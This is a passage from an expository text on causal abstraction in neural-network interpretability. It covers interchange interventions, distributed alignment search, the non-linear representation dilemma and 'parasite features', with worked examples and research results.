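τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Lᵢ is the system after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all its variables. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions in the same way. One can therefore change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both routes must end in the same state. Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the condition also covers ordinary agreement between outputs.

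In constructive abstraction, the basic form of this relation, every variable of the algorithm has its own group of units in the network. The groups do not overlap, and a function maps each group's activations to the value of its variable. Some units may belong to no group.

### A small network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for the task with two pairs. Its inputs are zeros and ones, and relu again replaces negative numbers with zero:

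```
p1 = relu(x1 − x2)              p2 = relu(x2 − x1)
p3 = relu(x3 − x4)              p4 = relu(x4 − x3)

q1 = relu(p1 + p2 − p3 − p4)    q2 = relu(p3 + p4 − p1 − p2)
q3 = relu(p1 + p2)              q4 = relu(p3 + p4)

y  = relu(q1 + q2 − 0.99·q3 − 0.99·q4)
```

The units p1 and p2 work like the two units that computed the distance between cities. Their sum is 0 if the objects in the first pair match and 1 if they differ. Units p3 and p4 do the same for the second pair. An output of 0 means the pairs agree, and a positive output means they do not.

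| First pair | Second pair | p1 + p2 | p3 + p4 | q1, q2, q3, q4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | agree |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | disagree |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | disagree |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | agree |

If the two -0.99 coefficients in the last line of the network were both +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer that they disagree. If both coefficients were zero, the network would still be right every time, so the task does not require q3 and q4.

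To compare the network with the algorithm, let B1 correspond to p1 and p2, with the value 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to p3 and p4 in the same way, C is 1 if y is zero, and the q units have no counterpart in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such alignment consists of three operations, dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here we drop the q units, merge p1 and p2 into one variable, and merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". Merging these values discards which of the two inputs was larger, although the network still encodes it.

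Take the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair is the same and whose second pair is different. The p units are (0, 0, 1, 0), y is 0.01, and the network answers that the pairs disagree. In the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair is different, so p1 and p2 are 1 and 0. Copying those two values into the run on the base gives:

- p = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- q = (0, 0, 1, 1)
- y = relu(−1.98) = 0, so the network answers that the pairs agree.

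The matching change in the algorithm sets B1 to 0, its value on the source input. B2 is already 0, so C = same(0, 0) = 1, which also means "agree". The first pair of the base input still contains two equal objects, but the network now responds as if they were different.

The q units depend only on p1 + p2 and p3 + p4, so every swap of this kind, for any pair of inputs, leads to one of the four rows of the table, where the network and the algorithm agree. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network.

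This holds only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes p1 and p2 both equal to 1. If someone set them both to 1, B1 would be "same", but with a matching second pair y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network would output "disagree". Constructive abstraction excludes such cases, because the functions from activations to values need not be defined for states that never occur.

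### When the variables do not line up with units

A person laid out this network so that each variable had its own units. Training has no reason to do so, and usually spreads a variable over many units that also carry others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the consequence with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

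h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

Suppose the algorithm stores the two inputs as V₁ and V₂ and checks whether both are 1, and we pair V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying V₁ from the source makes the algorithm output "true". Copying h₁ gives the network 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, a total of only 1.54, so it outputs "false". This alignment fails even though the network is correct on every ordinary input.

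The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the network has merely turned its two inputs through that angle. Turning the axes back gives new coordinates:

g₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

g₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Copying g₁ from the source now changes the base from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Converting this back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as the algorithm predicts. The network itself has not changed, and the earlier alignment failed because of the choice of axes.

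An alignment map specifies which part of a network's activation corresponds to which variable. Here it is a rotation followed by a choice of coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map as any one-to-one function on a layer's activation vectors, so that one can convert to the new coordinates, change some of them and convert back. Most studies allow only linear maps. Some limit is necessary because, as the paper proves, nearly any algorithm fits any network when the maps are unrestricted.

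### Learning the rotation

For a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
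3. In the rotated base vector, replace the dimensions for one variable with those from the rotated source vector. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
4. Make the matching interchange intervention in the algorithm and record its answer.
5. Adjust R so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors for the base and the source, the third step replaces h_b with

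h* = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s],

where I is the identity matrix and D has a 1 on its diagonal for each dimension to copy and zeros elsewhere. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the alignment changes. Researchers have to try several values for the number of dimensions, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that as well.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction to that degree. Researchers usually test only a sample of swaps, so even a perfect score is strong evidence of exactness but not a proof, whereas the four rows of the table for the hand-built network do prove it.

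### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects, a task they call hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector instead of a single 0 or 1. The network had three layers of relu units and was perfectly accurate, even on objects that were not in its training data.

The network was compared with three algorithms. The first computes whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. The second computes this only for the left pair and does everything else in a single final step. The third stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step. All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's answers could not be evidence for one over another.

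To test whether the rotation was necessary, they also looked for alignments with whole units. They searched groups of neighbouring units, and separately converted each learned rotation into the closest alignment that kept every variable on its own units. The table gives the best scores in the network's first layer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | With rotation | Search over groups of units | Closest alignment with whole units |
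|---|---|---|---|
| both "same" relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| left "same" relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from a 16-unit layer, using eight rotated dimensions for each relation. With one dimension for each, the score was 0.88. The high score for the algorithm with only the left relation is expected, because that algorithm is a less detailed version of the one with both relations.

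The search over units covered only neighbouring ones, and the 0.73 in the last column shows that it missed at least one better alignment. Even so, 0.73 is far from 1.00. In the later layers no method scored above 0.67, perhaps because the network had by then begun to combine the two relations into an answer. The scores with rotation are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same data to which they had fitted the rotation.

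Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions for the left relation held the two objects themselves, not yet compared. They searched those dimensions for a smaller subspace that carried the identity of the first object, but the score stayed at about 0.50. They concluded that the network had computed an abstract relation and no longer stored the objects there.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Talking to someone in a taxi entails talking to someone in a car, but a negation reverses the direction of entailment. A short program for this task has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Rotation gave a perfect score for the two variables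 together in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers.

However, the dimensions for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. They stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, although they had appeared to represent the relation itself. A perfect score therefore shows that the swapped dimensions carry enough information to determine the variable's value, but the network may not have calculated that value yet.

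### Networks that count

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applied distributed alignment search to a task with longer sequences. The network saw between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger, then had to produce one response for each item and stop. The data contained no names for numbers, and the training data left out sequences of 4, 9, 14 and 17 items.

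Two simple algorithms solve the task. One keeps a single count that rises with each item and falls with each response, and it stops when the count reaches zero. The other counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

Suppose a network has seen one item and given one response, so it is about to stop. Grant and colleagues replace its single count with the count from a sequence in which the network has just seen three items. If the network uses that count, it should give three more responses and then stop. The researchers judged a swap successful only if every remaining response was right and the network stopped at the right point, so a network could hardly succeed by luck.

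They trained two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which differ in how they update their state. With rotation, the GRUs scored 0.95 for the single count, but only 0.48 and 0.42 for the separate counts of items and responses. The LSTMs scored 0.99 for the single count and 0.54 for each of the separate counts. The method thus distinguished two algorithms that produce identical outputs.

Individual units were a poor guide to how the network tracked the count. In an LSTM with 20 units, the values of two units visibly rose and fell with the count. Copying in both values from another sequence had the predicted effect in only 40% of cases, and the errors showed no consistent pattern.

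When a minor change to the task made the items and the responses the same token, the LSTMs still scored 0.96 for the single count, but the GRUs fell to 0.37, although they solved the task as well as before. The main directions of activity in one of these GRUs suggested another method. At the trigger, the state jumped to the start of a second line and then moved along it in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a third algorithm to describe this, but with rotation it reached only 58%.

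A more general linear map, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them, raised the score for the single count in these GRUs to 0.99, but it also gave 0.97 and 0.98 for the two separate counts. The single count is the difference between the other two, which may be why this type of map can fit both algorithms. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these GRUs have a count variable as the earlier ones do.

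Transformers with two layers used another method. They recalculated the total at each step instead of keeping a running count, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response, sometimes also using the positions of the tokens. When Grant and colleagues replaced a whole activation vector after the first layer with one from another sequence, the network continued as it would have without the change in 96% of cases. They also prove that a transformer needs a further attention layer for each step of a running count, so two layers are not enough to keep one.

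### The principle and the three conditions for representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard's principle of "No Computation without Abstraction" holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation redescribes the system in new variables without losing information, as a rotation does. The constructive abstraction then groups these variables and discards information.

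The principle gives a necessary condition, but it is harder to say whether the condition is also sufficient. A circuit might compute D1 = same(A1, A2), never use it, and output D2, which it computes from all four inputs in one step. The three-step algorithm still fits this circuit if we translate D1 into B1 and same(D1, D2) into B2. But under this translation, setting B1 to 0 requires both fixing D1 at 0 and rebuilding D2 so that it computes whether the second pair differs. Many people would say that a circuit that needs so much rebuilding does not use the algorithm.

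Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the two match only through variables foreign to the way the network works, provided the aim is only to explain and control one fixed behaviour. If the aim is to predict what the network will do with new inputs, they want stricter limits on how the algorithm's variables are translated into the network's. An algorithm that matches only through foreign variables is unlikely to remain a good guide to the network's behaviour on those inputs.

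Algorithms work on representations, so they also need an account of when part of a system represents something. They use three conditions from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information:** the part carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the part can be wrong about the property.

In the hand-built network, p3 and p4 together meet all three conditions for "the second pair matches". They are equal exactly when the second pair matches, and the output depends on them. If the pair matches but someone sets p3 to 1, the network treats the pair as different and gives the wrong answer.

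A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from activation vectors, tests only whether the vectors carry information about that quantity. The two LSTM units that followed the count carried this information but did not control the count, so relying on a probe alone can be misleading. An interchange intervention also tests whether the network uses the information, and it puts the network into a state that is wrong about its own input, as misrepresentation requires.

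### Consequences for step 6

The hierarchical equality network illustrates step 6, the claim that a symbolic algorithm may explain what a trained network does. Nobody wrote the algorithm into the network. No alignment with whole units came close, but after a rotation the algorithm predicted the effects of changes inside the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the difference between the network and the algorithm is "thus one of implementation". This conclusion rests on an experiment, whereas the similar claim in step 2 about a learned heuristic rests on where a programmer drew the line between the loop and h.

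*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match the network's internal states. Step 6 needs the second kind. The distinction matters because networks can solve the same task by different steps, as the recurrent networks and transformers trained to count did.

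The test also distinguishes the two versions of the two-unit scoring network. Here the algorithm computes the distance and then makes the score minus the distance, and the distance corresponds to both units together. A city 2.5 to the left and one 2.5 to the right have the same distance, so copying both units' activations from one city's run into the other's should not change the score. The score stays at −2.5 in the original network but moves from −2.5 to −2 in the version with the changed weight, so the nearest-neighbour rule is not an abstraction of that version.

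For a trained solver, a researcher would have to propose a scoring algorithm with variables such as the distance to a city or its position on the boundary. The researcher would then find the dimensions that match these variables, copy their values from the solver's run on one map into its run on another, and check whether the solver chooses the city that the algorithm predicts. If the predictions were highly accurate on new maps, the researcher could say that the learned heuristic, and not just the loop around it, follows that algorithm on maps of that kind.

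Extending the claim to other inputs requires more evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, the same steps should work for arrows that point up or down, once the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with arrows, the algorithm describes at most what the child does with shapes and faces. Similarly, a solver that passed the test on random maps of 50 cities could fail on a map of real towns.

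## Whether the tests can single out one algorithm

A high score in an alignment search means that, under some translation between an algorithm and a network, the algorithm predicts the effects of swaps inside the network. This is good evidence about the network only if the search would have failed on a network that works differently. Philosophers pointed out long before such searches existed that a flexible enough translation fits almost anything.

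### Rocks, walls and made-to-order translations

John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's structure.

In 1988, Hilary Putnam gave a recipe for finding such matches. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, and we watch a rock for four minutes. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. We can label its states in successive minutes s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The recipe works for any other sequence of states, so the rock implements every machine of this kind.

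In these triviality arguments, the match between the system and the algorithm comes entirely from the definitions, which Putnam can write only because he already knows both sequences of states. Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold after interventions, but its alignment map is a translation too, and without limits on that map, a match can be constructed in the same way.

### Any algorithm for any network

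Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network meets five conditions, then any algorithm for its task fits it perfectly under some one-to-one alignment map. "Perfectly" means that the algorithm predicts the network's answer after every interchange intervention, including swaps in several layers at once. The conditions are:

- **Countable inputs.** One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
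- **No lost information.** In every layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the network give it, without a tie.
- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
- **Competence.** The network solves the task.

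Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third condition can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The small network for "x₁ and x₂", which outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, shows how the proof works. A roundabout algorithm for the same task computes a variable V, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It then outputs "true" if x₁ is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm is correct for all four input pairs, but the network only forms weighted sums and has no part that checks whether the inputs differ.

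We can still make the algorithm fit by numbering the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and giving the activation vector for input k the new coordinates (k, k). The first coordinate corresponds to V, and the second is the spare. Each coordinate identifies the input by itself, so we can work out V from the first and x₁ from the second.

Take input 3, (1, 0), as the base and input 1, (0, 0), as the source. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 3). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they stand for. In the algorithm, the swap sets V to 0 and leaves x₁ at 1, so the answer should be "true". We let (1, 3) stand for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which add up to 2, so the network outputs "true". There are twelve mixed pairs, and we can pick suitable activations for each.

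The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activation vectors, while each coordinate can take uncountably many values, so every coordinate can always be made to identify the whole vector. The spare unit preserves the values of earlier variables when a swap overwrites the other units. By the third condition, each answer has an activation vector that produces it. Small changes to the activations change the output only slightly, so all the vectors close to that one produce the same answer. There are therefore uncountably many vectors to choose from when placing the countably many mixed cases.

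The map in this construction is effectively a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It requires only that the network can distinguish between inputs and produce each answer, which a great many networks can do.

### Untrained networks that pass

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that a search would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map: selections of whole units, linear maps of the usual rotation type, and non-linear maps. For the non-linear maps, they used reversible neural networks, in which each layer can be undone.

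They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which the network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the scores for the "same" relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, they were nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depended on the kind of map, although it had seemed to show where the network stores the relations.

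They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% for the algorithm with both relations. The accuracy of simpler maps rose throughout training.

The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the network's activations contain the object's identity. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to find the alignment. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no alignment exists.

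The second task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is B in the first case and A in the second. The example is ABBA, so the answer is Juana.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with at least 160 million had learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models scored lower on this test after full training than with random weights.

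The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training, whereas maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network doesn't, so the algorithm must have come from the trained map. But the results also fall short of the theorem, because the score was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. The map had learned to handle particular names, and this did not carry over to others.

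### More than one answer for one network

Even without an extreme map, several algorithms may fit the same network. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that multiple algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Finding one good alignment therefore doesn't show that there are no others.

Two algorithms can fit the same network without conflicting. The two-unit network that scores cities fits both "compute the distance, then reverse its sign" and "compute the distance to the right and the distance to the left, then subtract both from zero". The second description is a more detailed version of the first, so a researcher can accept both.

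Rival algorithms are a bigger problem because they have different variables. In the counting experiments by Grant and colleagues, the result for one set of recurrent networks depended on the type of map used. The networks fitted neither the single count nor the two separate counts under rotations, but fitted both under general linear maps.

If the same variable seems to sit in two different subspaces, the network may hold two copies of it, or one of the subspaces may be an artefact of the search. The score doesn't distinguish these cases.

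### Keeping the map simple

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. It works for the roundabout algorithm. Keep (1, 0) as the base and let (s₁, s₂) be the source. After a swap under any linear map, h₁ + h₂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the source inputs:

h₁ + h₂ = k + αs₁ + βs₂.

The algorithm requires this value to be more than 1.8 for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1), where V is 0, and at most 1.8 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where V is 1. The first two values add up to 2k + α + β, so this total must be more than 3.6. The other two add up to the same total, so it must also be at most 3.6. No linear map can satisfy both requirements, so the network passes the test for its natural algorithm and fails it for this one.

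The restriction needs a justification, and the usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence for and against this hypothesis. The evidence against it includes recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, so the circle counts against only the narrowest version of the hypothesis, but the recurrent networks are harder to reconcile with it.

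A researcher who uses linear maps to find out how a network encodes its variables also assumes that the encoding is linear, and may miss variables encoded in other ways. Unrestricted maps avoid this assumption but find variables that the network doesn't encode. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They were inclined to think that the close match between the linear scores and the accuracy of the Pythia models supported linear encoding, but said they could not formalize this intuition.

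One could instead penalise each map for its complexity. Researchers who worked with probes faced a similar problem, since a powerful probe may memorise the answers. Their proposals included subtracting what a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy and complexity together, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. A measure of this kind would penalise the construction in the proof, because a lookup table for a thousand inputs needs an entry for each of almost a million mixed pairs, whereas a rotation in two dimensions needs one angle. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled this for probes.

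### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add one unit to it. The unit is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing links, so it can't affect the model's output.

Now propose an absurd algorithm: if the subject is masculine, use a singular verb, and if it is feminine, use a plural verb. It should not fit, because the model ignores gender when it chooses between "is" and "are". To see how it can fit, let g be the activation of the added unit and n the model's position along the direction that controls verb number. Suppose the verb is plural when n is above 0, and n is −0.5 for every singular subject. Then:

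- "The man next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5);
- "The woman next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (1, −0.5).

Suppose we take the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, and copy the position along it from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two sentences differ by (2, 0), which has a component of √2 along this direction, so the swap adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". The absurd algorithm predicts both continuations, and the map is only a rotation by 45°.

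The swap takes a difference in gender from a unit that has no effect and uses it to change the value along a direction that controls number. *Parasite Features* calls this kind of match a parasite feature, because the search has combined a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can use different ones, which makes it more powerful. If r is the reading direction and w the writing direction, copying one coordinate changes the base activation to

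h* = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

where r · w = 1. Suppose the added unit were only −0.1 or +0.1. No rotation could then raise n by more than 0.1, so the verb would stay singular. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), however, the difference of 0.2 in gender adds (0.2, 1), which takes n from −0.5 to 0.5.

The 2026 theorem states when a linear map can do this. Let k be the amplification, meaning how far the swap moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference that it reads. It is enough that some k satisfies

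(m + t) / 2d < k < gap / spread.

2d is the distance between the two classes of input along the reading direction, and the spread is the largest difference within a class. Beyond t, the steering direction determines the output. Ordinary activations extend at most m along that direction, and all are at least the gap away from the threshold. The lower limit ensures that swaps between classes change the output, and the upper limit ensures that swaps within a class don't. The condition doesn't require the two directions to be related. A second theorem covers rotations, which need the classes to be further apart because they can't amplify.

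### Gender, carrying and sentiment in real models

A real model's activations already differ between sentences about men and women, so no unit has to be added. Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd agreement rule on Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. With the linear map included, swapping gender had a strong effect on the number of the verb. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect. In GPT2-medium, rotations alone did about as well as rotations with the linear map, perhaps because they had also found parasites.

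A researcher would be unlikely to believe this rule, partly because the model still writes "is" after "the woman" without intervention. The second task is more worrying because the algorithm looks sensible and gives the right answers. To add two-digit numbers, the algorithm adds the ones digits, checks whether the sum exceeds 9, and carries 1 to the tens if it does. Llama3.1-8b solves more than 99% of these problems, but earlier attempts to find the carry variable with rotations had failed.

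The search succeeded with the extended map. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Copying the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Under the usual interpretation of such tests, this would show that the model adds by carrying.

Three checks suggest otherwise. In the first, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had identified and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. The researchers ran the same check on subject-verb number agreement for comparison. Singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, as one would expect of a variable the model uses.

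For the second check, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the plane may matter slightly, but the model hardly depends on it. The result is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a disabled part.

In the third and most informative check, the researchers trained new maps in which a carry had to change the answer by some amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Nobody adds this way, yet every map succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. Since the search finds a carry worth 7 as readily as one worth 10, it provides no evidence that the model uses a carry worth 10. The result doesn't rule out a carry variable, and *Parasite Features* allows that the model might represent one non-linearly.

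Whether a parasite is a false explanation depends partly on what the explanation is for. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which the reading direction has no effect on the output and ordinary inputs do not activate the writing direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not wrong merely because it uses directions without an effect. The carry alignment is enough for someone who only wants to change the answer from 91 to 81, but it reveals little about how the model arrived at 91.

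### Asking for predictions about new inputs

Testing alignments on inputs that were not used in the search should catch many bad ones. For example, the non-linear maps for indirect object identification did poorly with new names. A lookup table would also fail, because it has no entries for new inputs.

Testing on new words doesn't expose every parasite. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8b sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Although all the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, copying the topic from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert, or the reverse, raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label by a factor of 37 on average. The model's representations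 of food and entertainment generalize across words, so a map that uses the topic also works on new words.

A more demanding version is to ask whether the algorithm predicts the network's own successes and failures on new inputs, without any swap. The circuit with an unused part, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*, shows what this involves. Compare it with M, the three-step algorithm for two pairs:

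```
M:    B1 = same(A1, A2)
      B2 = same(A3, A4)
      C  = same(B1, B2)

M*:   D1 = same(A1, A2)
      D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))
      C  = D2
```

The translation that turns M* into M is B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2).

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, which the translation turns into B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. If we set B1 to 0, M predicts C = same(0, 0) = 1. In M*, setting D1 to 0 changes nothing else, because no other part depends on it. The swap succeeds only if we translate first, change B1, and translate back, which gives D1 = 0 and D2 = same(0, 0) = 1. The answer changes because the translation has altered D2. As in the language model with the added unit, the swap reads from a part that affects nothing else and writes to a part that determines the output.

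M and M* respond differently to errors. If B1, the part of M that compares the first pair, is stuck at "same", M gives the wrong answer whenever the first pair differs, which is 8 of the 16 possible inputs. If D1 is stuck in the same way, M* still answers all 16 correctly. The same difference would appear without deliberate damage if a new kind of object caused B1 or D1 to make a wrong comparison.

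A researcher could apply this to addition by reading the supposed carry from Llama's activations and looking for sums where the reading is wrong. If the model uses this variable, the tens digit of its answer should be off by one on those sums. If the answers are right anyway, either the reading comes from something the model doesn't use, or other parts of the model correct the error.

In practice this evidence can be scarce, because an accurate network makes few mistakes on familiar inputs. When a prediction is wrong on unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm may have been a poor description all along, or the network may use it only for familiar inputs. For instance, the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on chains of assignments followed the chain on some inputs and used a shortcut on others. In either case, the researcher learns which inputs the description covers.

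### Learning speed

Another test might be how quickly a network learns a related task. A network that already computes an algorithm's variables should need little training on a new task that uses the same variables.

Suppose we keep the circuits M and M* fixed, add to each one output unit whose only inputs are the intermediate variables, and train that unit to output whether the second pair matches. This is easy for M, because the unit only has to copy B2, which is the answer. For M*, the unit has to compute same(D1, D2), which is "yes" for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and "no" for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No single weighted sum with a threshold can produce this pattern, for the same reason that no linear map could produce it for the roundabout algorithm, so the unit would never learn the task from M*, however long we trained it.

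But if the new task is to report whether the first pair matches, the unit learns it equally fast with either circuit, because D1 is available in M* even though M* doesn't use it. Fast learning, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that a circuit uses D1.

Learning speed also depends on factors that have little to do with the algorithm, such as the size of the training steps and how similar the new data are to the old. And if training can change all the weights, the network that learns the new task is no longer the one under study. Learning speed is therefore most useful for comparing networks of the same design that received different training. The comparison works best with several related tasks, chosen so that their expected order of difficulty depends on which algorithm a network uses.

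### What a researcher can claim

Suppose a rotation aligns a few dimensions of a trained tour solver with the variable "this city lies on the convex hull". Suppose also that, in 95% of cases, swapping their values between maps changes the next city as a proposed scoring rule predicts. The researcher can then conclude that these dimensions distinguish hull cities from others on maps like those tested, and that changing them controls the choice of city. To conclude that the solver uses the hull without intervention, she needs to rule out other explanations for the 95% result.

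| Control | How to apply it to the solver | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | repeat the search on a solver with random weights | a similar score, because the map must then supply the rule |
| Rival algorithm | replace "on the hull" with "near the edge of the square" | a similar score for the rival |
| Absurd target | make hull membership control a preference for cities with even numbers in the input list | success, because the search can then join unrelated directions |
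| Removal | delete the dimensions from the activations | tours that stay the same |
| New inputs | use maps whose cities all lie near the middle of the square | choices that no longer follow the rule |

The controls catch different faults. An untrained solver would reveal a map that is too powerful, but it might not reveal a parasite, because a parasite needs a direction that steers the output, and such directions may appear only with training. The trained solver would then score high and the untrained one low, making the claim look better supported than it is. The absurd target is the control for parasites. It adds little work because it needs only a new set of target answers for the same search. This kind of control cast the most doubt on the carry variable.

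Ruling out rival algorithms takes more thought, because the result depends on which rivals the researcher thinks of. "On the hull" and "near the edge of the square" will score about the same on random maps, so she should choose new inputs for which the two rules give different answers.

If the alignment passes all five controls, she can say that the solver's choice of city depends on hull membership as the rule describes, for the kinds of map she tested. She should report the class of alignment maps and the rival rules along with the score, because a different class or a better rival rule could change the conclusion.

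## When a symbolic description fits a network only approximately

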